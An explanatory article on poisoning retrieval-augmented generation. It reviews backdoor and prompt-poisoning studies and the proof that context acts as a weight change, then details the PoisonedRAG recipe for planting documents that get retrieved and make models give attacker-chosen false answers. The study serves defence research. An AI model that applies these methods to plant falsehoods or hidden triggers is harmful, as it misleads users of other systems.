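# Retrieved documents as inference-time poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation

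## How retrieval-augmented generation works, and what poisoning and evasion mean

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering systems in which a search program fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes the answer with those documents as part of its input. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay fixed once training ends. Retrieval makes up for this by supplying facts that are newer than the training data or never appeared in it, such as a company's price list. Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews both rely on retrieval.

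Retrieval also means that a person who can put a text where the search program will find it can change the model's answers without any access to the model. Security researchers often call this poisoning, by analogy with an older attack that corrupts a model's training data. How far the analogy holds depends on how retrieval-augmented generation works.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and connected these to a fairly small text generator. One advantage was that people could update the system without retraining it, by replacing the collection with a newer one. This also means that an attacker who can edit the collection may be able to change the system's answers.

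### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into chunks. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that large chunks obscure their central point and small ones break up the meaning. A second program, the encoder, then turns each chunk into an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of typically several hundred numbers. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The stored chunks and an index of their vectors make up the knowledge base.

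When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too and looks for the stored vectors closest to it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text T for a question Q as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q is the encoder for questions and f_T the encoder for texts (some retrievers use a single encoder for both). Sim is a measure of similarity. It may be the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, or the cosine similarity, which does the same after scaling both vectors to length one. The retriever returns the k texts with the highest scores, the top-k. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten during training. Searching 21 million vectors one by one would be slow, so they used an approximate search that skips most of the comparisons.

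Many systems add a reranker, a slower and more exact model that compares the question with each text on a longer first list and picks the final top-k. According to Mu and colleagues, the mainstream design now combines vector search with keyword search.

Finally, a program pastes the chosen texts into a prompt, together with the question and the developer's standing instructions. This prompt is the model's context. The model draws on both the context and its weights, so it can sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved texts don't contain the answer. On one standard set of questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built did so in 11.8 percent of such cases.

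The 2020 design differed from current practice in a way that matters for security. In one of its two versions, the generator read each passage separately with the question, and the system then combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage, and the sum runs over the top-k passages. Each term is the probability of the answer given one passage, weighted by how well that passage matched the question. Current systems usually put all the passages into one context instead, so a false passage can affect how the model processes the true ones.

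### One question, four documents

Suppose a museum runs a visitor chatbot with a knowledge base of four short texts. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding has only two numbers, and Sim is the dot product. All the figures are invented. A visitor asks when the museum's car park closes, and the encoder turns the question into the vector (0.8, 0.6).

| Text | Where it came from | Vector | Score |
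|---|---|---|---|
| The museum's car park now closes at midnight. | Visitor review | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.98 |
| The car park closes at 8 p.m. | Museum website | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| The galleries close at 6 p.m. | Museum website | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 |
| The building was a grain store until 1921. | Local history wiki | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.00 |

The score of the official notice, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.96. With k set to 2, the retriever returns the review and the notice, so the model has to answer from a context with two different closing times. With k set to 1, the model gets only the review and no sign that another source disagrees. A reranker might move the official notice to the top, which would correct the answer at k = 1, but at k = 2 the model would still receive both texts.

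The formula doesn't measure whether a text is true or who wrote it. The gallery hours are accurate and come from the museum itself, but they are left out because they are about something else. An honest mistake and a deliberate lie in the same words get the same score. For the lie to work, the text must score high and then sway the model, and Zou and colleagues built their attack around those two conditions.

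### Who can write to a knowledge base

The museum's problems began when it added visitors' reviews to the collection. Many other organizations also take in text from people they do not control.

- Employees can add files to a company's private collection, and one of them may be dishonest or have a stolen password.
- Anyone who knows an email address can write to the mailbox behind it, which becomes a knowledge base as soon as an AI assistant searches it.
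- Wiki editors can change pages that many systems copy. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could tamper with 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents.
- Anyone with a website can write to a system that searches the open web, and so can people who post on social media or publish code. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, add that attackers can use ordinary search engine optimization to lift their pages in the results.

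A newer entry point is the memory of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps and store records of earlier work. Researchers have planted records in this memory that later steered an agent's plans and actions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as the same kind of attack on a different data store.

Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 42 describe attacks that begin by inserting content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defense papers focus on that stage, by checking or repairing the collection itself. Inserting content before retrieval appeals to attackers because a text in the collection persists from one query to the next, so a single edit can reach many people who never had any contact with the attacker.

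### In-context learning

When the museum's model reads the review, its answer changes without any change to its weights. This is usually called in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, for a model's ability to pick up a task from its input alone. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, supplies the French without further training. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns something new in such cases or recognizes a pattern from its training data.

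In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that a kind of in-context learning occurs wherever earlier text substantially improves the prediction of later text. Simple cases include repeating an item after a delay or working out what a pronoun refers to, while translation from examples is a narrow, more complex case. Answering from a retrieved document, such as a sentence about a car park, falls well within this definition, though one could fairly object that it is not learning in the sense of learning from worked examples. The definition is a proposal about terminology, but usage seems to be moving in that direction. *CLBench-V* (2026), a test of models that work with text and images, uses "context learning" to mean extracting and applying facts, rules or procedures from a given context without training.

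The wide definition makes the poisoning analogy appealing because, if reading a document is a form of learning, a false document looks like bad training data.

### Data poisoning

In the strict sense, data poisoning acts through training and changes the model's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples.

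Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. The NIST taxonomy describes an incident involving VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files and continually updates itself from user uploads. Attackers submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family.

Backdoor poisoning trains a model to misbehave only when a trigger appears. In a well-known early case in image recognition, the attacker added a small patch of pixels to some training pictures and gave them a false label, and the model then gave that label to any picture with the patch. For language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest experiments of this kind up to that time. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from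 scratch and mixed in documents that began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The outcome depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training data. The biggest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were just 0.00016 percent of their training data.

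Gibberish is easy to measure, but an attacker is unlikely to want it. False facts are closer to what a planted document carries, and *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* reports a simulated attack that used them without a trigger. Replacing 0.001 percent of the training text with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors.

### Evasion and indirect prompt injection

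In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that an already trained model gets wrong. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In a standard case, small changes to an image of a stop sign have led vision systems to classify it as a speed limit sign. The attack does not affect the model or its training, so the model will still label an unaltered stop sign correctly.

A backdoor attack partly resembles evasion, because someone has to present the trigger to the model after training. Vassilev and colleagues say backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input.

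In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions, rather than false statements, in material that a model will read on someone else's behalf. For example, an email might contain instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to forward private messages to the sender. The attack arrived with chatbots that read web pages and email. Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea and tried it on real products, including Bing Chat, which could read the user's open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. Instructions on the page took effect even when the user could not see them. Models are vulnerable to this attack because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text.

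The false museum review is an example of knowledge corruption, an attack that works through false statements in the knowledge base. It states a closing time and contains no instructions to the model. A filter can look for text that addresses the model and tells it what to do, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. That approach doesn't help with the review, because a wrong closing time looks like any other. One document can contain both injected instructions and false statements, and either method works only if the retriever fetches the document.

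### The question for the cases

A planted document resembles poisoned training data because the attacker stores it in advance, in a collection that somebody else maintains, and it then affects every user whose question retrieves it. It also resembles an adversarial input, because it reaches the model only at inference and leaves the weights unchanged. Persistence alone does not make it poisoning, since an adversarial input such as an altered stop sign can also mislead every passing car for months. Official taxonomies and researchers classify such attacks differently.

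Whether planted documents behave like poisoned training data or like adversarial inputs affects how to defend against them. If they behave like poisoned training data, findings such as the near-constant 250 poisoned documents should help estimate how many an attacker needs, and defenses designed for training sets should also work for knowledge bases. If they behave like adversarial inputs, the size of the collection should matter little once the retriever has selected the documents. Defenders would then do better to examine what reaches the model with each question, and deleting the planted document should end the attack, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

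## The proof that context acts like a temporary change to a model's weights

Some machine learning systems have no weights. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores labeled examples, which serve as its model, and does nothing more until a new case arrives. Then it finds the k stored examples most similar to the new case and assigns the label that most of them have. With k set to 3, a spam filter of this kind would compare each incoming email with the emails in its store and mark it as spam if at least two of the three closest were spam.

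To get a particular scam email through, an attacker can add two near-copies of it to the store, labeled as legitimate. Since the label comes from a vote, one can prove how many corrupted examples it takes to change it. Adding the copies meets NIST's definition of data poisoning because it inserts samples into the training data. Yet the copies do nothing until the scam email arrives, and deleting them completely undoes the damage. So a planted document isn't ruled out as poisoned training data just because it acts only at inference and stops acting once someone deletes it.

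kNN-LM, a language model design from 2019, stores a vector for each stretch of text in a collection, together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, it finds the stored vectors closest to the current text, turns the words that followed them into probabilities, and mixes these with the prediction of an ordinary language model. Anyone who adds text to the store changes the prediction directly, by an amount the mixing formula determines. A RAG system runs a similar search but has no such formula. Its model processes the retrieved text as input, and the effect depends on what the model's weights do with it. Mathematical work from 2025 partly answers whether this amounts to a kind of retraining.

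### From a document to a change of weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts. The attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each vector separately, beginning by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Because the MLP handles one vector at a time, a retrieved document can influence the last token of a question within a block only through the attention layer.

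Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, built a proof on this fact. Let x be the last token of the question and C the context. The attention layer gives A(x) when the model reads x alone and A(C, x) when it reads the context too. To get the same output without the context, it is enough to find a change ΔW to the matrix such that

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Write δ for the shift that the context causes, A(C, x) − A(x). The requirement then becomes ΔW A(x) = W δ, and one solution is

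ΔW = (W δ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where A(x)ᵀ is the vector written as a row and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying both sides by A(x) confirms it: A(x)ᵀ A(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², the two cancel, and W δ remains. The only condition is that A(x) isn't zero. Infinitely many other matrices would do the job. This is the smallest of them, measured by the sum of squared entries, and it has no effect on any vector at right angles to A(x). It also has rank one, which means that its rows are all multiples of a single row.

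In the museum chatbot example, the visitor asks when the car park closes, and the false review is the context. Using invented numbers and vectors of length two, suppose that A(x) = (1, 2) without the review and A(C, x) = (3, 1) with it, and that W has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

- The shift δ is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), and W δ = (2, 1).
- ‖A(x)‖² is 1 + 4 = 5. Multiplying (2, 1) by the row (1, 2) and dividing by 5 gives a ΔW with the rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.4). The second row is half the first, as rank one requires.
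- The changed matrix W + ΔW has the rows (1.4, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.4). Multiplied by (1, 2), it gives (3, 4).
- The original matrix multiplied by (3, 1) also gives (3, 4).

From here on the two computations are identical, so a chatbot that reads the false review produces the same output as one that never saw it but has slightly different weights.

The full theorem also allows for removing only part of the context. In a RAG system, that part could be one planted document, while the developer's instructions and the true documents remain. The shift δ is then the difference that the planted document makes given the rest of the context, so the same false review corresponds to a different weight change depending on whether the official notice is also present.

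In real transformer blocks, some of the context's effect bypasses W because the block adds its input back to its output. Dherin and colleagues account for this by also correcting a vector that the MLP adds at the end. When they tested the result on a ten-layer transformer, the outputs of the original and altered blocks agreed to about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the proof to every token position and to a more realistic arrangement of the block's parts.

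The change is a rank-one change to an MLP matrix, the same kind that researchers use to edit facts in language models. Dherin and colleagues think that such edits may act on the same mechanism that a model uses to adapt to its context. If so, a planted document would resemble a targeted edit of a single fact more than a general corruption of the model.

### Tests on Gemma 3 and Falcon

The 2025 proof relied on a vector added at the end of the MLP, which many newer models lack. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues removed this requirement in a 2026 ICML paper, *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. In Google's Gemma models, two matrices read the MLP's input, and each gets its own rank-one change. Adjusting the vector that rescales the MLP's output makes up the remaining difference. More generally, they show that an exact change exists whenever adjustable weights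 can compensate for a different input to the MLP and can also shift its output by any desired amount. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and mixture-of-experts models meet these conditions. A block that fixes the length of its output vector and has no adjustable scale would not, but they know of no real model built that way.

For a whole model, the procedure works layer by layer. A program first runs the model with the full context and records the output of every block. It then runs the model without the context and changes each block's weights so that its output matches the record. One test used the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and a prompt requesting a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars by an annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the altered model without the prompt picked the same token as the original model with the prompt at every step. With the less precise 16-bit numbers common in practice,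 agreement fell to 87.5 percent because the method divides by values close to zero. A more stable version of the calculation brought agreement back to 100 percent. Falcon 7B matched at every step even with 16-bit numbers, and the method also worked on a larger Gemma model when the context included an image.

These tests confirm that the algebra holds in real models despite rounding errors. They used harmless prompts and a few short outputs, so they provide no evidence about false documents. The equivalence still applies to false documents, because the proof does not depend on what the context contains.

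### The limits of the equivalence

That generality is also the result's main weakness as an argument about poisoning. A weight change exists for any text, so the theorem doesn't show whether a document persuades the model, which has to be tested empirically. If the model reads the false review and rejects it, some ΔW reproduces the rejection. If the context is a recipe unrelated to the question, there is a ΔW for that too, probably a small one. The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights.

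The change also depends on the question. Suppose another visitor asks about the galleries, and the attention layer gives (2, −1) for this question without the review. This vector is at right angles to (1, 2), so the ΔW from the car park question has no effect on it: both W and W + ΔW turn it into (2, 1). Reproducing the review's effect on the gallery question requires a new ΔW. Every token of every answer needs its own ΔW, which is how Goldwaser and colleagues calculated it in their tests. A poisoned model, by contrast, uses one set of altered weights for everything. Calculating ΔW also requires running the model with the document in its context, so the change disappears when the retriever stops fetching the document.

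The context's effect can be made permanent, at least approximately. Dherin and colleagues took a one-layer transformer trained on simple numerical problems, calculated the weight changes for up to 100 different queries with the same context, and fitted a single fixed change to all of them. The more queries they used, the better this fixed change worked on new ones. But someone has to carry out this extra step, so an attacker can't make the effect permanent just by planting a document.

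The same algebra applies to evasion attacks. Suppose an image classifier begins by multiplying an image's pixels p by a matrix W, and an attacker's stickers on a stop sign change the pixels by d. Then W(p + d) = (W + ΔW)p, with ΔW = (W d)pᵀ / ‖p‖². Few people would conclude that the stickers had poisoned the classifier's training. The equivalence is compatible with treating planted documents as either poisoned training data or adversarial inputs, so we can't use it to decide which they are closer to. It shows only that we can infer little about how strongly a document can alter a given answer from the fact that the stored weights don't change.

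### The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent

A stronger claim, that a model performs gradient descent internally while reading its context, would support the poisoning analogy much better. Gradient descent is the usual training method, in which a program measures the model's error on some examples and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If a model did this as it read, a false example in the context would do its damage in the same way as a false example in the training data.

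von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this can happen in a simple case. The task is linear regression, where the context contains pairs of inputs x_i and answers y_i, and the goal is to find a matrix M such that M x_i comes close to y_i. One step of gradient descent changes M by

ΔM = −(η/N) Σ (M x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

where N is the number of pairs and η sets the size of the step. They wrote down weights for a single simplified attention layer that make its output equal to the prediction after exactly one such step. When they trained layers of this kind from scratch on regression problems, the trained layers behaved almost identically. They also noted a close link to kernel smoothing, a method that averages stored answers according to how similar their inputs are to the new one. Kernel smoothing is a softened form of the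 nearest-neighbor method, so in this special case the comparison with a store of examples is quite exact.

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues made the claim for real language models. They described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means training a finished model further. Using a simplified form of attention, they expressed the effect of the examples in a prompt as an addition to a weight matrix. They then compared prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT models on six classification tasks, with up to 32 examples. Of the test items that fine-tuning corrected, prompting with the same examples also corrected an average of 86 percent in the smaller model and 89 percent in the larger one.

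This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. In judging film reviews, the larger model's accuracy was 71.4 percent without examples, 76.9 percent after fine-tuning and 95.0 percent with the examples in its prompt. A method that is right on 95 percent of items will also be right on most of the items any other method gets right, whether or not the two work alike.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raises broader objections. The regression experiments train a model only on the kind of task it is later tested on, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. If the weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed were scaled to the size of LLaMA-7B, two of the matrices would have to be more than 99.99 percent zeros, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The order of examples in a prompt also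 affects a language model's answer, but standard gradient descent averages over all examples and gives the same result in any order.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) defends the comparison, arguing that the conflict over order is easy to reduce by having gradient descent take the examples one after another, as Dai and colleagues did. However, Shen and colleagues had tested two order-sensitive methods and found that LLaMA-7B's in-context answers were far more sensitive to order than either. They also compared fine-tuning the model on examples with putting the same examples in its prompt, and the two gave clearly different probabilities for the next word. When the task was sorting news stories by topic, fine-tuning on 8 examples gave an accuracy of 42 percent. It took 512 examples to reach 69 percent, roughly what a few examples in the prompt achieved.

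Later theory supports a limited version of the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to carry out one step of gradient descent if its training data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not. Dherin and colleagues write their weight changes as gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additions can be written this way. Attention can apparently carry out gradient descent, but it seems doubtful that large language models usually do so.

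Where the description fits, each example contributes to ΔM in the formula above in proportion to its error, and nothing limits the size of a single contribution. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) proves that an attacker can take over the prediction of such a linear transformer by changing one token of its context. The paper traces this weakness to the learning method, which works well on honest data but doesn't protect against a corrupted example.

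### Poisoned examples in the prompt

In 2024, two groups directly tested whether poisoned examples in a prompt act like poisoned training examples. Both used classification tasks, and most of their models are now several generations old.

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied a system that draws five labeled examples at random from a dataset and puts them in the prompt. Its attack, ICLPoison, assumes that the attacker can edit part of the dataset but doesn't know which model will read it, so the attacker uses an open model as a stand-in. For each example, a program searches for small edits that push the stand-in's internal vectors as far as possible from their normal values in every layer. It may swap up to five words for synonyms, replace up to five characters or append up to five tokens, and it leaves the label correct. The accuracies on film reviews,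 in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Clean examples | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.8 | 89.7 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4 | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |

The poison for the two GPT models came from Llama 2, which partly explains why it affected them less. Llama 2's own scores are odd because they are below the roughly 50 percent that guessing between two labels would give. The model must have reversed the labels or answered with something else.

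The random-label column is the most relevant to the comparison with training-data poisoning. Assigning wrong labels is the classic way to poison a training set, but in a prompt it did little harm on this task, though it cut Llama 2's accuracy from 73.1 to 43.6 percent on an emotion recognition task. Carefully chosen edits to correctly labeled examples did far more damage, which makes ICLPoison resemble an evasion attack. The defense results also suggest this resemblance. When GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned film reviews, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 20.4 to 80.2 percent for attacks that added tokens, but only from 18.5 to 52.1 percent for attacks that substituted synonyms.

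Accuracy also fell further as the share of poisoned examples rose, by more than 7 points with 10 percent of the dataset poisoned and by 15 points with 20 percent. This is what one would expect if examples were selected at random. A prompt with five examples has a 41 percent chance of containing at least one bad example when a tenth of the dataset is bad, and a 67 percent chance when a fifth is. A retriever doesn't choose at random, so an attacker who writes for a particular question can get a bad example into the prompt much more often.

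*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes ICLAttack, which reproduces a backdoor through the examples in a prompt. The attacker writes these examples and adds a harmless sentence about watching a 3D film to some of the negative reviews, leaving all labels correct. When a user's review ends with the same sentence, the model tends to call it negative whatever else it contains. With OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, this worked in 99.8 percent of cases, while accuracy on reviews without the sentence stayed at 91 percent. Larger models were not much safer, with success rates of 98.2 percent for OPT-66B and 86.6 percent for Falcon 180B. Once more than four examples contained the added sentence, the attack succeeded over 90 percent of the time.

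A few lines of context can produce the behavior that otherwise requires poisoned training, including normal answers when the trigger is absent. But the effect is fragile. Moving the trigger from the end of the texts to the beginning reduced the rate for OPT-6.7B from 99.8 to 36.2 percent. ICLAttack also requires more control than planting a document does, because the attacker needs control over the whole set of examples and, in this version, a trigger in the user's own text.

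### The same false fact in a prompt and in training

Neither attack involves false facts, but two later studies put the same falsehoods into both a model's prompt and its training. Their purpose was different, because safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief, such as that nobody is testing it, to see how it behaves.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, ranging from a golfer's invented career decision to a wrong law of gravity. For the prompt condition, they had another model write 20 system prompts (standing instructions) for each fact, each as convincing as possible, and kept the best one. For the training condition, they fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

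Prompting and fine-tuning gave similar results on indirect tasks. A model given the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F by either method would use it when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The results differed when the researchers told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, or had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned model mostly defended it unless it contradicted basic science or history. In measurements of the models' internal activity, plausible false facts looked much like true ones after fine-tuning but remained distinguishable after prompting.

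Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar gap in Qwen3-8B. They placed a false fact in a marked field of the system prompt and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. The unmodified model did so in only 9 percent of cases on simple questions. The other 91 percent included answers in which it went along with the false fact but named the prompt as its source, as it almost always did. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also surfaced inside the unmodified model much more often when it dealt with a false fact than when it had been given none, but this did not happen in models fine-tuned on the fact. The researchers could narrow the gap only by training the model. After fine-tuning on documents about 10,000 other false facts, each preceded by the fact in the prompt, it acted on new ones without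 naming the source in 86 percent of cases.

The comparison is slightly uneven because Slocum and colleagues compared one prompt with 40,000 documents. The prompts were also system prompts, which models may treat differently from retrieved text. Still, both studies suggest that a false statement in the context leaves the model's contrary knowledge in place, so a challenge can bring it back, whereas fine-tuning often overrides that knowledge. This may not help the victim of a planted document much, since few users argue with an answer over four turns. A challenge can also only bring back what the model learned in training, which usually doesn't include details like the closing time of a museum's car park.

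## The PoisonedRAG attack and the two conditions a planted document must meet

In the experiments on false beliefs, the researchers put each falsehood directly into the model's prompt. Someone who plants a document in a knowledge base has less control. The retriever selects only a handful of documents from perhaps millions, and even if the planted one is among them, others may contradict it. Zou and colleagues formalized this problem in PoisonedRAG, an attack they posted in 2024 and published at USENIX Security in 2025.

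### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker picks a set of target questions and chooses a false answer for each. In the paper's running example, the question is who heads OpenAI and the target answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add N texts per question to the knowledge base but can't read the texts already there, see the model's weights, or send the model test questions.

The attack has a black-box version, in which the attacker has no access to the retriever, and a white-box version, in which the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can calculate the score of any text. The white-box version is realistic when a system uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. Zou and colleagues also justify it with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

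### From the goal to two conditions

Let D be the knowledge base, Γ the set of planted texts, Q_1 to Q_M the target questions and R_1 to R_M the answers the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the Γ that maximizes

(1/M) Σ 1[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ]

where E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ) is the top-k for question Q_i once the planted texts have joined the collection. The bracket 1[...] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The whole expression is therefore the attack success rate, the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

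An attacker in this position can't calculate the expression, because that requires both the knowledge base and the model. Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions on each planted text P that an attacker can try to meet without access to either.

The retrieval condition, which comes from the E in the formula, is that P must be among the k texts the retriever returns for Q. The generation condition, which comes from the equals sign, is that the model must answer R when P is the only text in its context. PoisonedRAG sets this second condition on the reasoning that a text that produces R alone is more likely to produce it alongside other texts.

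Only the retrieval condition follows strictly from the formula. If the retriever returns none of the planted texts, the attack does not change the context. The generation condition is more of a rule of thumb, because a text that persuades the model when alone may fail beside one that contradicts it. Two texts that fail separately might also succeed together, for instance if one states that the museum has switched to its summer timetable and the other gives a false summer timetable.

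### Splitting the document in two

Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. In the museum example, the question about the car park had the vector (0.8, 0.6). If the retriever uses the same encoder for questions and texts, a planted text that repeats the question gets the same vector and a score of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00, higher than that of any text in the collection. But it gives no closing time, so it can't change the answer. A vivid story about late parking on concert nights might change the model's answer, but its vector could be too far from the question's for the retriever to select it.

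Zou and colleagues meet both conditions by building each text from two parts. One part gets the text retrieved, and the other makes the claim that leads the model to give the attacker's chosen answer.

The attacker first has a language model write the claim. In the main experiments, GPT-4 received the question and the target answer and wrote a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to that answer. The attacker then gave GPT-4 the passage as its only context, asked the question and checked the answer. If it didn't match the target, GPT-4 wrote another passage, up to a limit of 50. On average, this took between one and three attempts. The model that writes the claim doesn't have to be very good or the same as the one under attack. With Llama 2 7B as the writer and two sample passages to imitate, the black-box attack still succeeded on 92 percent of questions in one dataset.

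In the black-box version, the planted document opens with the target question, word for word. No other text is closer to the question, and repeating it doesn't weaken the claim that follows. The result reads like an FAQ entry.

In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and then adjusts the lead to solve

lead = argmax Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(lead ⊕ claim))

where ⊕ joins two texts. A method called HotFlip does the adjusting. It uses the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement words would raise the similarity most, and swaps them in. This takes about 26 seconds per text and often leaves a jumble of loosely related words in front of a fluent claim.

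### Success rates on Natural Questions and two other datasets

The tests used three public collections of questions, each with its own knowledge base. Natural Questions (NQ) contains real Google searches and 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several texts, and 5,233,329 Wikipedia texts. MS-MARCO contains Bing searches and 8,841,823 web texts. The researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer for each question. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever, a public model called Contriever, returned the top five results for each question.

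With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97 percent of the NQ questions, 99 percent of the HotpotQA questions and 91 percent of the MS-MARCO questions. Without an attack, the same system answered 70, 80 and 83 percent of the questions correctly, respectively. The black-box attack had success rates between 88 and 98 percent against seven other models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna.

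Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the response. This test occasionally counted failed attacks as successes. For example, GPT-4 once replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality. When the researchers checked the NQ answers by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97 to 92 percent against GPT-4 and rose slightly to 98 percent against PaLM 2.

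White-box access raised the planted texts' share of the top five results on NQ from 96 to 100 percent, but the success rate with PaLM 2 stayed at 97 percent. For Llama 2 13B on MS-MARCO, the success rate fell from 91 to 74 percent. The researchers suspect that HotFlip's substitutions slightly change the text's meaning, and that including the full question also helps persuade the model. If they are right, splitting the text reduces the conflict between the two conditions but does not remove it.

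The size of the collection made almost no difference. In another test, the researchers planted the texts among 21,015,324 passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, nearly eight times as many as in NQ. The black-box success rate was 95 percent for the NQ questions, 100 percent for those from HotpotQA and 94 percent for those from MS-MARCO. Souly and colleagues similarly found that the number of poisoned documents needed in training is nearly constant, though the reason is probably different. A retriever passes only k texts to the model, so the number it discards hardly matters, whereas training uses the clean documents too.

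The attack was also narrow. Planted black-box texts appeared in the results for 0.3 percent of 1,000 untargeted questions, and none of the answers changed. Targeted poisoning of training data is meant to be just as narrow.

The attack succeeded somewhat less often against more elaborate systems. Self-RAG trains a model to judge when it needs retrieved texts and to criticize its own output, and CRAG adds a program that grades the retrieved texts for relevance. On NQ, the black-box attack succeeded 77 percent of the time against Self-RAG and 78 percent against CRAG. Grading for relevance can't do much against a text that opens with the user's exact question. Against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, the success rate ranged from 52 percent on MS-MARCO to 72 percent on NQ.

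All these models are now old, and PaLM 2 is no longer available. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the original code against ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Success on NQ was between 54 and 76 percent. In their standard setup, planted texts still filled 96 percent of the top five, so they were retrieved as often as before but misled the models less often. This was partly because GPT-4o-mini, which they used to write the claims, often failed to produce a convincing one within the permitted number of attempts. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, success was about 20 percent higher.

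### Texts that meet only one condition

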